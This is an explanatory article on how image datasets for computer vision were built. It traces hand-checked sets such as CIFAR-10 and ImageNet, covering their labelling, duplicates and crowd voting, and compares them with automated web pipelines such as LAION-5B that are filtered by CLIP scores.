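# How image datasets for computer vision are built: human-checked collections and automated web pipelines

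## What an image dataset contains, and who decides what goes in it

An image dataset is a collection of digital pictures with some information about what each one shows. Researchers use these datasets to train and test computer vision programs, which recognise objects, sort photographs, describe scenes or generate new pictures. Nearly all of these programs now learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so the choice of examples largely determines what a program can do.

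Around 2009, researchers usually built large collections by gathering pictures from search engines and paying people to check them. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both from that year, were built this way. Since about 2018, the largest collections have come from programs that take pictures and nearby text from copies of the web and keep whatever passes a series of automatic tests. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, put the new collections at about 1,000 times the size of ImageNet, counting only the 1.2 million ImageNet images that researchers usually train on. Collections that large are too big for people to check. Someone who looked at one item a second, without sleeping, would need about 185 years to get through LAION-5B, a 2022 collection of 5.85 billion items.

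### Images, labels, and training and test sets

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, for example, is 32 pixels on each side, and each of its 1,024 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky's download page for the set, describes a file format that puts a label, a number from 0 to 9, before these values. A separate text file lists the class name for each label. The label for a cat is 3, so "cat" is on line 3 of the list, counting from zero.

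In a classification dataset, a label is a class name from a fixed list, and the model learns to predict it from the pixels. Newer datasets mostly hold image-text pairs instead, in which each image comes with text that someone wrote for it or placed beside it. Much of this is alt-text, which a web page supplies as a substitute for the image and which screen readers read aloud and search engines index. Alt-text can be terse; in *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) searched their collection for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset, and the first result had the text "sun snow dog".

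Researchers divide a labelled dataset into a training set and a test set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class. During training, the model predicts a label for each image, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct label more likely next time. Researchers then run the model on the test images, which it has not trained on, and report the share it labels correctly. If the training set contains a copy of a test image, this score is less reliable because the model may have memorised the answer.

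A test set needs more reliable labels than a training set. Suppose 5% of the training images labelled "cat" show a mix of dogs, foxes and cushions. The other 95% consistently teach the model what a cat looks like, and no one mistake recurs often enough to form a pattern of its own. In a test set, each wrong label counts a correct answer as a mistake. If 300 of 10,000 test labels are wrong, a model that names every picture correctly scores 97%. A worse model that has learned the labellers' habits, such as labelling lynxes as cats, could score higher. When the best models score within a point of each other, these errors can change which one ranks first.

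Training can tolerate only a limited amount of error. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, tested a simple classifier that labels an image by a vote among the labels of the 100 most similar images in a collection. Recognition was better when people had checked the images in the collection than when it held raw search results. Systematic errors are worse than random ones because more data only repeats them. If half the images under "crane" show the bird and half the machine, a model will learn that both belong there.

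### From a list of concepts to a release

All builders of image datasets follow roughly the same steps, though some merge or reorder them. They start by choosing concepts. The makers of CIFAR-10 picked ten everyday classes. ImageNet's makers took theirs from WordNet, an English dictionary arranged as a hierarchy, in which each concept is a set of synonyms called a "synset". WordNet has around 80,000 noun synsets. LAION-5B has no list of concepts, so it contains whatever images people happened to publish on the web with a description.

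The builders then gather a candidate pool, which is all the images they have before any checking or filtering. The pool has to be much larger than the dataset. Deng and colleagues wanted 500 to 1,000 good images per synset, but only about one search result in ten matched the synset, so they collected more than 10,000 candidates per synset on average.

The next step is to decide what each image shows, and methods differ sharply in how they do this. Before and after this step, dataset builders also remove duplicates, broken files, images too small to be useful, and pornographic or illegal material. Some of this cleaning is quick enough to do first. Schuhmann and colleagues discarded any item with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data before checking whether the text and image matched.

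The last step is releasing the dataset. Anyone can download CIFAR-10, images included, as a single file of about 160 megabytes. Gadre and colleagues released CommonPool as a URL index, a table of image addresses and texts that each user uses to download the images. An address can stop working or later lead to a different image. To help users detect replaced images, they also published a digital fingerprint of each original.

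### The older datasets also came from the web

Researchers built CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from images found on the web, not from photographs they took or commissioned, and earlier datasets used the web too. Li, Andreetto and Ranzato (2022) write in *Caltech 101* that they collected that set in September 2003. It has 101 object categories, most with about 50 images. The images came from Google Images, according to *Caltech 256*, the description of its successor, and people then removed by hand those that did not fit their category. Tiny Images, from 2008, holds 80 million small pictures that its makers got by entering WordNet's nouns into image search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-checked subset of Tiny Images, and UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* entry warns that it may contain sensitive material because of this origin. ImageNet's candidate images also came from search engines.

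Even in these older sets, a search engine made the first guess at a label by linking the picture to a query. Having people check those guesses made a large difference. Deng and colleagues estimate that between 10% and 25% of the images in Tiny Images, where nobody checked the search results, are clean. For ImageNet, crowd workers (people paid per small task through an online platform) voted on each candidate image. Deng and colleagues had a separate group of people re-check 80 synsets and found 99.7% of the images correct.

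Datasets differ in whether a person or a program decided which images to keep and what to call them. For LAION-5B, a program decided which images to keep by scoring how well each text fitted its image and discarding pairs below a cut-off. It is harder to say who chose the labels, because a person usually wrote the alt-text, but for a web page, and nobody building the dataset read more than a sample. People also chose the cut-off and the scoring program. Those few decisions apply to billions of items, whereas ImageNet's workers made millions of decisions, each about a single item.

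### How CLIP compares an image with a text

That score usually comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), a program OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two neural networks, called encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Both lists have the same length, so they can be compared directly, and CLIP is trained to give an image and a text that belong together vectors that point in similar directions.

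Cosine similarity measures how similar the directions are. For an image vector $u$ and a text vector $v$ it is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $u\cdot v$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\lVert u\rVert$ is the length of $u$. With two numbers per vector one can do it by hand. Take an image at (3, 4) and a text at (4, 3). The products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, both vectors have length 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A second text at (4, −3) gives 12 − 12 = 0, so it is unrelated to the image. The measure runs from −1 to 1 and ignores length: a text at (8, 6) would also score 0.96. When $u$ and $v$ come from CLIP, the result is the pair's CLIP score.

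The vectors mean nothing until training has shaped them. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes training on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet with a single task, predicting which text goes with which image. The training program draws a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image $i$ with every text $j$. Only the $N$ combinations with $i=j$ are real pairs. The program then changes both encoders so as to reduce

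$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right text for image $i$, out of all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for text $i$, out of all the images. If both were 1 for every pair, the loss $L$ would be zero. The method is called "contrastive" because the other pairs in the batch serve as the wrong answers, so nobody has to write any or label anything. *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes the task as finding the right text among 32,768.

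The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in score count. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.01, and an image scores 0.30 with its own text and 0.25 with one other text. Dividing the gap of 0.05 by $\tau$ gives 5, and $e^5$ is about 148, so the model gives the right text a probability of over 99%. A true pair only has to score higher than the alternatives, and its score can be far below 1. LAION-5B's cut-off of 0.28 for English pairs is therefore stricter than it looks.

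CLIP can also classify images for a test without training on that test's labelled training images, which is called zero-shot classification. Its web training data may well include many images of the same classes. To separate dogs from cats, in OpenAI's example, one gives the text encoder "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the sentence that scores higher with the image. A test with 1,000 classes needs 1,000 such sentences. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of test images classified correctly this way. Schuhmann and colleagues report that CLIP raised the best zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 11.5% to 76.2%.

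Filtering a dataset uses the same calculation, but compares each caption's score with a fixed cut-off instead of with the scores of competing sentences. The filter therefore has CLIP's weaknesses. OpenAI found that CLIP was only slightly better than random guessing at counting the objects in a picture, so a CLIP-based filter probably does little to remove a photograph of three dogs captioned "four dogs".

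### Precision and coverage

Any process for selecting images can keep ones that don't match their labels or discard relevant ones. Label precision reflects the first kind of error and is the share of images under a label that show what the label names. Coverage reflects the second and is the share of relevant images in the candidate pool that end up in the dataset.

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{relevant images kept}}{\text{all images kept}}\qquad\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{relevant images kept}}{\text{relevant images in the pool}}$$

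Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 candidate images for "whippet" show a whippet. A strict checker keeps 600 images, of which 597 show a whippet, so precision is 99.5% and coverage is 59.7%. A lenient checker keeps 1,500, of which 900 show a whippet, so coverage rises to 90% but precision drops to 60%. Raising or lowering a CLIP cut-off involves a similar trade-off between precision and coverage. For image-text pairs, precision is the share of kept pairs whose text describes the image. This standard is vaguer because a text can be partly right.

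CIFAR-10's creators told their labellers that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out. The effect of this policy depends on which relevant images are left out. If they are the unusual ones, where the object is half-hidden or in a cluttered room, the images in the dataset will be less messy than real scenes. Deng and colleagues tried to prevent this by encouraging workers to accept images regardless of clutter, the number of objects, or whether the objects were partly hidden.

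Builders can measure precision by checking a sample of the finished dataset. Coverage is harder to measure because someone has to search the discarded items for good ones. Schuhmann and colleagues report that the CLIP cut-offs removed around 90% of 50 billion candidates. This figure doesn't measure coverage, which depends on how many of the roughly 45 billion discarded pairs had text that fit the image.

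The table lists eight datasets by date. COCO contains images of everyday scenes, with objects marked and captions written by people. Gadre and colleagues did not check whether the text and images in CommonPool match, because they meant it as raw material on which other researchers could compare filters.

| Dataset | Year | Size | Source | Who or what checked the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 2003 | about 9,100 images | Google Images | People, by hand |
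| Tiny Images | 2008 | 80 million images | Image search engines | Nobody; the search term became the label |
| CIFAR-10 | 2009 | 60,000 images | Tiny Images | Paid students, then the researchers |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 3.2 million images at publication, 14.2 million by 2010 | Image search engines | Crowd workers, by vote |
| COCO | 2014 | 330,000 images | Flickr, a photo-sharing site | Crowd workers |
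| CLIP's training set | 2021 | 400 million pairs | Public internet sources | A program that matched texts to 500,000 search queries |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5.85 billion pairs | Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages | Size and length rules, then a CLIP score cut-off |
| CommonPool | 2023 | 12.8 billion pairs | Common Crawl | Programs, for unsafe content and copies of test images only |

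## CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: student labellers and a pool of search results

All of CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, which Torralba, Fergus and Freeman built to find out how well a program could recognise objects by copying the labels of similar pictures in a huge collection. As *80 million tiny images* describes, they took 75,846 non-abstract nouns from WordNet and sent each to seven search engines, including Google, Flickr and Altavista. Over eight months their program downloaded 97,245,098 images, up to 3,000 per noun. They then removed duplicates under the same noun and images of a single flat colour, which left 79,302,017 images under 75,062 nouns. They did not remove duplicates across nouns, so the same photograph could appear under both "tabby" and "tabby cat". The UC Irvine ML Repository now lists the collection as retracted.

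Their hardware couldn't handle full-size copies, so they shrank each image to 32 by 32 pixels as it arrived. In a test with 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and forests, Torralba and colleagues found that people still recognised more than 80% of colour images at this size, only 7% fewer than at full resolution. People could recognise some small objects within a scene but not when the objects were cut out and shown alone.

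To see how often the search term was the right label, Torralba and colleagues checked 3,526 images by hand, drawn from the first 250 results that each engine gave for a word. Accuracy dropped after about the 100th result and settled at around 44%. Deng and colleagues estimated that far fewer of the images, 10% to 25%, are clean. Some of the gap may come from lower-ranked results, which the hand check did not reach, and some from a stricter definition of "clean". Results were better for more specific nouns, which helped the makers of CIFAR-10 because they relied heavily on such nouns.

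### How students and researchers chose the images

*Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) used about 2 million of the images, without labels, to train models of what pictures look like in general. Testing whether those models helped with recognition required reliable labels, so Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton produced a labelled subset, named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded the project.

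Each student was assigned one class and decided whether each image found under that class's name belonged, throwing out those that did not. Since the pool had only about 3,000 images per noun, the student also went through images found with narrower terms from WordNet, such as "cargo ship", "ocean liner" and "frigate" for ships.

The student labellers judged each image mainly by whether they would be likely to use the class name if asked for one basic category for the main object. Under their written instructions, they had to reject cartoons and line drawings but could keep a fairly realistic drawing with texture. They also had to reject pictures with several equally prominent objects, even if all were of the right class. If a class name had two meanings, as "mouse" does, only the main one counted. Unusual viewpoints and cluttered backgrounds were welcome.

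Knowing the class in advance can bias a labeller, since someone looking for frogs may see one in a green smudge. The instruction sheet therefore allowed partly hidden objects only if the student might have labelled them correctly "without priming", which is hard for students to judge about themselves.

The researchers paid the students by the hour, so that rushing gained them nothing, and then checked every submitted label themselves. Krizhevsky does not report how many images the students rejected or how many mistakes the researchers caught.

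Next came duplicates. For two images $x$ and $y$, each a list of 3,072 values from 0 to 255, the researchers computed the distance

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{3072}(x_i-y_i)^2}$$

and treated pairs below a threshold as duplicates. An identical copy has a distance of 0. If saving a picture again as a JPEG changes every value by 2, the distance is about 111, and Krizhevsky set the threshold high enough to catch copies of this kind. Brightening the picture by 10 levels, however, gives a distance of about 554, although a person would see the same photograph. A threshold high enough to catch that might also remove different photographs with similar colours, such as two planes against a blue sky.

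Finally, the researchers divided each class at random between the training and test sets.

### Classes that do not overlap

The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The researchers defined them so that no object could belong to more than one. "Automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks, which could fit either class.

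CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, including one for pickup trucks, and none of them appears in CIFAR-10. Each class has 600 images, 500 for training and 100 for testing. Each image has a fine label for its class and a coarse label for one of 20 groups of five similar classes. A turtle, for example, has the coarse label "reptiles", along with crocodiles, dinosaurs, lizards and snakes. Some groups are less natural. One puts rockets with lawn-mowers and streetcars. Another puts mushrooms with fruit and vegetables, though Krizhevsky admits on the download page that they aren't really either.

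Krizhevsky describes the method for CIFAR-100 as identical to that for CIFAR-10, but some rules were looser. Labellers could keep pictures showing several objects if the class name was plural, as in "apples". In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) also found some line drawings and cartoons in CIFAR-100.

### Search terms and the make-up of each class

The students started from search results, so the search terms shaped what each class contains. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, matched each CIFAR-10 image to its exact copy in Tiny Images to find the noun used as the search term. They used these terms to build a new test set with the same mix of terms, and every model they tried scored lower on it than on the original. The table gives their figures as shares of each class.

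| Class | Most common search term | Share of class from that term | Share from the class name itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | stealth bomber | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| Automobile | coupe | 12.6% | 9.0% |
| Bird | cassowary | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| Cat | tabby cat | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Deer | elk | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| Dog | pekingese | 12.2% | 6.7% |
| Frog | leopard frog | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| Horse | arabian | 11.2% | 0.8% |
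| Ship | passenger ship | 7.8% | 3.1% |
| Truck | dump truck | 8.9% | 6.5% |

Adding up related terms makes the skew clearer. About 40% of the airplane images came from terms for military aircraft. Around two-thirds of the dog images came from names for lapdogs and toy breeds, and over a third of the bird images came from names for flightless birds such as ostriches and emus. Eagles, owls, ducks and penguins are missing from the 25 most common bird terms. Perhaps the students worked down WordNet's list of narrower terms and stopped once they had enough images.

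A search term is only a rough guide to what an image shows. About 4.2% of the horse images came from searches for "dawn horse", an ancestor of the horse that died out long before photography. These images presumably show modern horses or are realistic paintings. Students accepted them because they only had to decide whether the picture showed a horse.

The random split gave the training and test sets nearly the same mix of search terms. A model that recognises Pekingese well but sheepdogs badly can therefore still score highly on CIFAR-10's dogs.

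### Near-duplicates that survived

Barz and Denzler searched for test images that also appear in the training set. They trained a small neural network on the training images and compared the vectors it produced, which change little when someone shifts, stretches or recolours a picture. They paired each test image with the training image whose vector was closest. One person then went through the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 pairs in a row contained two clearly different images.

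In CIFAR-10, 286 test images had a duplicate in the training set and 39 had one within the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. In CIFAR-100 the counts were 891 and 104, or about 10%. Most of these pairs were two edited versions of the same photograph, and the rest were mainly different but very similar photographs. Only CIFAR-100 had exact copies, so Barz and Denzler suspect that its makers skipped the pixel-distance check. Narrow classes may also run out of distinct pictures sooner, since it is easier to find 5,000 different birds than 500 different maple trees. The pool probably contributed too, because it still contained repeats across nouns and the students searched under several names for the same thing, such as "pekingese", "pekinese" and "peke".

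The number of duplicates depends on how a duplicate is defined. Recht and colleagues inspected the ten nearest matches for each CIFAR-10 test image and counted any pair with the same object in the same pose. They found about 800, or 8% of the test set. For *Datamodels* (2022), crowd workers picked out training images that showed exactly the same object as a test image.

ResNet-110, a standard image-recognition network, made no mistakes on the CIFAR-10 test images that had duplicates in the training set, while its error rate on the whole test set was 5.3%. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates in both test sets with new pictures from Tiny Images and called the result ciFAIR. Across six models, the error rate rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The models' ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and only two models swapped places on CIFAR-10.

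Removing duplicates explains only part of the rise in error on CIFAR-10. ResNet-110's error rate rose by 0.51 points, or 51 images, and all the new mistakes must be among the replacements because the other test images did not change. There were at most 325 replacements, so the model got at least 15% of them wrong, about three times its usual rate. If it had made mistakes on the replacements at its usual rate, its error rate would have risen by only about 0.16 points. On CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives a rise of about 2.3 points, compared with an actual rise of 3.2, so removing duplicates explains most of the change.

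### What many people see in the same image

CIFAR-10 gives every image a single label, even when people would disagree about it. To measure that disagreement, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues paid 2,571 crowd workers to label the 10,000 test images for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). Each worker labelled 200 images, choosing from the ten classes. The images were enlarged to 160 by 160 pixels, according to *Capturing human categorization of natural images*. The researchers discarded the answers of 14 workers who failed checks with obvious images. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 answers, about 51 per image.

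*Scaling and Disagreements* reports that people mostly agreed on labels, with an observed agreement of 0.92, where 1 would mean that everyone always chose the same label. It attributes most of the disagreement to poor image quality. Even if the classes are mutually exclusive, people may be unable to tell whether a brown blur is a deer or a horse.

Peterson and colleagues then trained models to predict the spread of answers instead of one label. If $p(c)$ is the share of people who chose class $c$, and $q(c)$ is the probability the model gives it, training reduces

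$$-\sum_c p(c)\log q(c)$$

Suppose 80% of people label a picture "cat" and 20% label it "dog". A model that predicts 80% and 20% has a loss of 0.50, and one that predicts 99% and 1% has a loss of 0.93. With the single label "cat", the losses would be 0.22 and 0.01, so training would push the model towards near-certainty about a picture that one person in five labelled "dog". Training on the human answers instead of single labels raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.5% to 84.5%. Both figures are low because the researchers trained the models on the small test set and tested them on the training set. The models trained on human answers were also much less confident when they were wrong.

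Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected labels from three paid workers for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to make CIFAR-10N. Workers earned 3 cents for ten images, with a two-minute limit and a bonus for doing many. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images. A single worker's label differed from the original about 18% of the time, and a majority vote cut this to 9.03%. Workers confused trucks and automobiles far more often than other classes.

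These differences reflect the workers and their working conditions as well as the ambiguity of the images. Wei and colleagues put the corresponding error rate in CIFAR-10H at only about 5%, and its workers had larger pictures, no time limit and attention checks. For CIFAR-10N, the researchers split the images at random into ten batches, and the rate of full agreement ranged from 40% to 70% across them. Random batches of 5,000 should be about equally hard, so the workers must account for most of that range. On roughly 240 images, 0.48% of the set, all three workers agreed with each other but not with the original label. These cases are more informative, because either the original label is wrong or the picture misleads nearly everyone.

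Wei and colleagues also tested how such mistakes affect training. A standard model scored 92.9% when trained on the original labels and 87.8% when trained on the majority-vote labels. It scored 92.1% when trained with artificial errors that had the same rates of confusion between classes but were spread at random over the images in each class. Human mistakes appear to be more harmful because they cluster on images that look alike.

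For CIFAR-100, one worker labelled each image, choosing first a group and then a class within it. The answers differed from the original fine labels 40.20% of the time. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common answer was a wrong class. The students in 2009 had an easier task because they already had a candidate label from the search term, such as "pine", and only had to decide whether the picture fitted it. Their labels may well be correct, but in some cases the evidence was probably in the text of the web page and not in the 32-pixel image.

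## ImageNet: search queries, crowd votes and a stopping rule

Each of CIFAR-10's student labellers was responsible for one class, and the researchers could check everything the students submitted. Deng and colleagues wanted far too many classes for that approach, planning to collect about 50 million images in roughly 50,000 synsets for ImageNet. The 2009 release covered 5,247 synsets from 12 branches of WordNet, such as mammals, vehicles and furniture. ImageNet never reached its planned size, but it grew to 21,841 synsets with an average of 650 images each, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

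### From synsets to search queries

Using synsets as classes keeps different meanings of a word apart. WordNet has separate synsets for crane the bird and crane the lifting machine, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that ImageNet has a class for each. But search engines in 2009 relied mostly on captions and tags, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), so a search for "crane" could return images of both.

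For each synset, a program sent all the synonyms to several search engines. The ImageNet team's poster, *Construction and Analysis of a Large Scale Image Ontology*, lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. An engine typically returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the team created more queries by adding words from parent synsets, which are broader concepts. They added a word when it also appeared in WordNet's definition of the synset. WordNet defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England", so the program also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". The team then translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using versions of WordNet in those languages.

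After the program removed duplicates, synsets had over 10,000 candidate images on average, but the number varied widely. In a 2010 talk, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, project leader Fei-Fei Li gives counts for mammals that range from 118,500 candidates for "humankind" to 90 for *Algeripithecus minutus*, an extinct primate.

The estimate that only 10% of search results would be correct came from the work on Tiny Images. When the ImageNet team measured its own candidates for mammals, an average of 26% were correct. The share was highest for bottlenose dolphins, at 80%, and only 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar. There is no shortage of walrus photographs, so the 4% for walruses probably reflects other uses of the word. The 10% estimate looks about right for the whole project. Yang and colleagues put the number of candidates at over 160 million, of which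 14.2 million, or about 9%, ended up in the dataset. The true share of good candidates must have been somewhat higher, since the checking also threw out some good images.

### The question put to workers

The team recruited crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a page of candidate images with the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and clicked on every image that contained the object.

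The definition mattered because some synsets have surprising meanings. One "keyboard" synset is a rack with hooks for hanging keys, and one "box" is a marked area on a baseball field. Fei-Fei reports that some workers did not read or understand the definitions, so the team added a quiz on them. Workers could also report that a concept was impossible to picture.

ImageNet's workers only had to decide whether an object was in the picture, whereas the CIFAR-10 students were asked about the main object. A photograph of a dog on a sofa could therefore pass under both "dog" and "sofa". *Flaws of ImageNet* points out that the workers also saw no alternative labels, such as similar classes. A yes-or-no question makes the work fast, and it makes narrow classes feasible because far more people can confirm a Welsh springer spaniel from a description than can name one. But someone who has just read a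 description of only one spaniel breed may well say yes to a different one.

### Votes, confidence and when to stop

Some workers made mistakes or ignored the instructions, and even careful workers could disagree. In an example from Deng and colleagues, six workers judged whether each of three pictures showed a Burmese cat. Three said yes to the first picture, four to the second and all six to the third.

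Several votes per image would help with this, but the right number depends on the class. Ten votes on whether a picture shows a cat would waste money, while two on whether it shows a Burmese cat would let in too many mistakes. The team therefore let the votes themselves determine how many were needed, separately for each synset:

1. Take a random sample of the synset's candidates and collect at least 10 votes on each image.
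2. From these votes, build a table that gives, for each combination of $y$ yes votes and $n$ no votes, the probability $c(y,n)$ that an image with those votes is good.
3. For every remaining candidate, collect votes and look up $c(y,n)$ for the count so far.
4. Stop when the confidence reaches a threshold set in advance.

Deng and colleagues published part of the table for two synsets:

| Yes votes | No votes | Confidence for "cat" | Confidence for "Burmese cat" |
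|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Deng and colleagues did not publish their threshold, so this example uses 0.95. A candidate for "cat" with two yes votes has a confidence of 0.97 and goes into the dataset. A candidate for "Burmese cat" with two yes votes has a confidence of 0.83, and a third yes raises it to 0.90, so the voting continues. At 0.90, the odds are 9 to 1 that the picture is good, and each of the last two yes votes roughly doubled the odds. If that continued, a fourth yes would make the odds 18 to 1, a confidence of 0.947, which is just short of the threshold. A fifth would make them 36 to 1, a confidence of 0.973. Deng and colleagues also mention five as the number of workers that a Burmese cat might need.

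A yes vote and a no vote roughly cancel out. Two yes votes and one no vote give a "cat" candidate a score of 0.85, the same as a single yes vote. Rejection presumably worked the same way in reverse, although the published description covers only one threshold. If the rejection threshold had been 0.05, two no votes would have eliminated a "cat" candidate (0.02) but not a "Burmese cat" candidate (0.12).

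Collecting ten votes on each of the 160 million candidate images would have taken 1.6 billion votes, while an average of three per image would take 480 million.

The table's weakness is that it depends entirely on the crowd's judgment. Deng and colleagues do not explain how they decided which images in the initial sample were good, but most likely they used the majority of the ten or more votes. That works if workers make different mistakes. If most of them mistake another brown cat for a Burmese, their answer will count as correct in the table, and further votes will make it look more certain. The team planned to have experts check difficult synsets later.

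The votes also gave the team a measure of how hard a concept is to recognise. If a share $f$ of workers say yes to an image, the poster defines the disagreement about it as

$$d=-\left[f\log_2 f+(1-f)\log_2(1-f)\right]$$

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes split evenly. An image with eight yes votes out of ten has a disagreement of 0.72, and one with three out of ten has 0.88. The average over a synset's images gives a score for the synset. Workers tended to agree most on everyday categories, and less on very broad or very narrow ones.

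For some synsets, no image received a majority of votes, and Deng and colleagues concluded that these concepts are hard to show in a picture. About 20% of the synsets in the 2009 release had very few images. Some, such as the vespertilian bat, had few images on the web. Others had definitions that couldn't be checked from a photograph, such as a horse being two years old.

Requiring agreement also favors the most distinctive pictures of a concept, because workers agree on those most easily. Yang and colleagues give the example of the class "Bahamian", where most of the images show people in traditional costumes that Bahamians wear only on special occasions. The same effect probably occurs with animals and objects, though less strongly. A Burmese cat facing the camera in good light is likely to get enough yes votes sooner than one asleep under a chair, whatever the instructions say about accepting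 partly hidden objects.

### What the 99.7% figure measures

The 99.7% precision figure comes from independent checks of 80 synsets, which Deng and colleagues picked at random from every level of the mammal and vehicle branches, from broad classes to individual breeds. That precision is higher than the worked example would predict. With a threshold of 0.95, about 3% of the cat pictures accepted on two yes votes would be wrong by the table's own estimate. Either the real threshold was much stricter, or the checkers missed some of the same mistakes as the voters. The figure is about 99% elsewhere in the same paper and "over 97%" on the poster.

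Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 test images from the ImageNet challenge themselves and found five errors, so 99.7% of the labels were again correct. This sample was not limited to mammals and vehicles, which makes the original figure more believable. But because five errors is a small count, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1% and 0.8%.

Both checks measured only precision, not coverage, so nobody knows how many good images the voters rejected or what those images had in common. The original check covered two of the twelve branches, which together held 1,690 of the 5,247 synsets. A label could also pass while describing only a small part of the picture. A photograph of a desk with a monitor, a mouse and a coffee mug is a correct image for any of the three, but a model that answers "monitor" will be marked wrong if the label is "mouse".

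The independent checkers may also have lacked the expertise to catch some errors. Deng and colleagues do not describe who they were, and people who cannot tell two similar breeds apart will not notice when voters confuse them. Later studies that looked more closely found that many more than 0.3% of the labels were faulty.

### Who did the work, and for what pay

The team did not start with crowd workers. Fei-Fei and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, describe two earlier attempts, the first of which relied on undergraduates. The plan at that point was for 40,000 synsets with 10,000 candidates each and about three people per image. At two images a second, that comes to

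$$\frac{40{,}000\times 10{,}000\times 3}{2}=600{,}000{,}000\ \text{seconds}\approx 19\ \text{years}$$

for one person who never stops. With a working year of 2,000 hours it would take about 83 years.

In its second attempt, the team had a program do part of the sorting, with people helping it. The team gave this up because a dataset sorted by a machine could only be as good as the best programs of the day, and ImageNet was meant to help build better ones. Builders of the later web datasets chose to have programs do the sorting.

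The team discovered Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2008. ImageNet had no images in July 2008, 3 million by December and 11 million by April 2010. Fei-Fei and Deng reported a workforce of 49,000 people from 167 countries. If each of the 160 million candidate images received three votes, the average worker cast nearly 10,000 votes, although the work was probably spread very unevenly.

*On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021), a critical history of ImageNet, points out that its creators did not disclose what they paid workers, which countries supplied the most workers, or anything about who the workers were. In the 2010 talk, Fei-Fei showed a slide that read, "So are we exploiting chained prisoners?", followed by survey results about Mechanical Turk workers in general. According to the history, these showed that most did the work on top of a full-time job and earned less than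 $100 a week from it.

The best evidence on hourly pay comes from several years later. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The average employer paid over $11 an hour, but lower-paying employers posted far more of the work. Because pay varied so much between employers, the median is not a reliable estimate of what ImageNet's workers earned.

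*On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* also objects to settling disagreements by majority vote, arguing that this treats workers as interchangeable and assumes that everyone sees a picture in the same way. The objection has less force when the answer does not depend on who is looking, as with whether a cat is a Burmese, because disagreement then mostly reflects what workers know. Whether someone looks like a philanthropist has no such answer, so a majority vote can only record a stereotype. The stopping rule gives some protection because it requires more agreement for classes that divide people, which leaves those classes with fewer images. It does not help when most workers share the stereotype, and Yang and colleagues later found that many classes describing people cannot be shown in pictures.

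### Choosing the 1,000 classes of the challenge

Researchers usually use "ImageNet" to mean a subset of 1,000 classes from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a contest held every year from 2010 to 2017. The full collection is awkward for a contest because its classes overlap. For example, a picture of a German shepherd could correctly be labeled "German shepherd", "dog" or "mammal".

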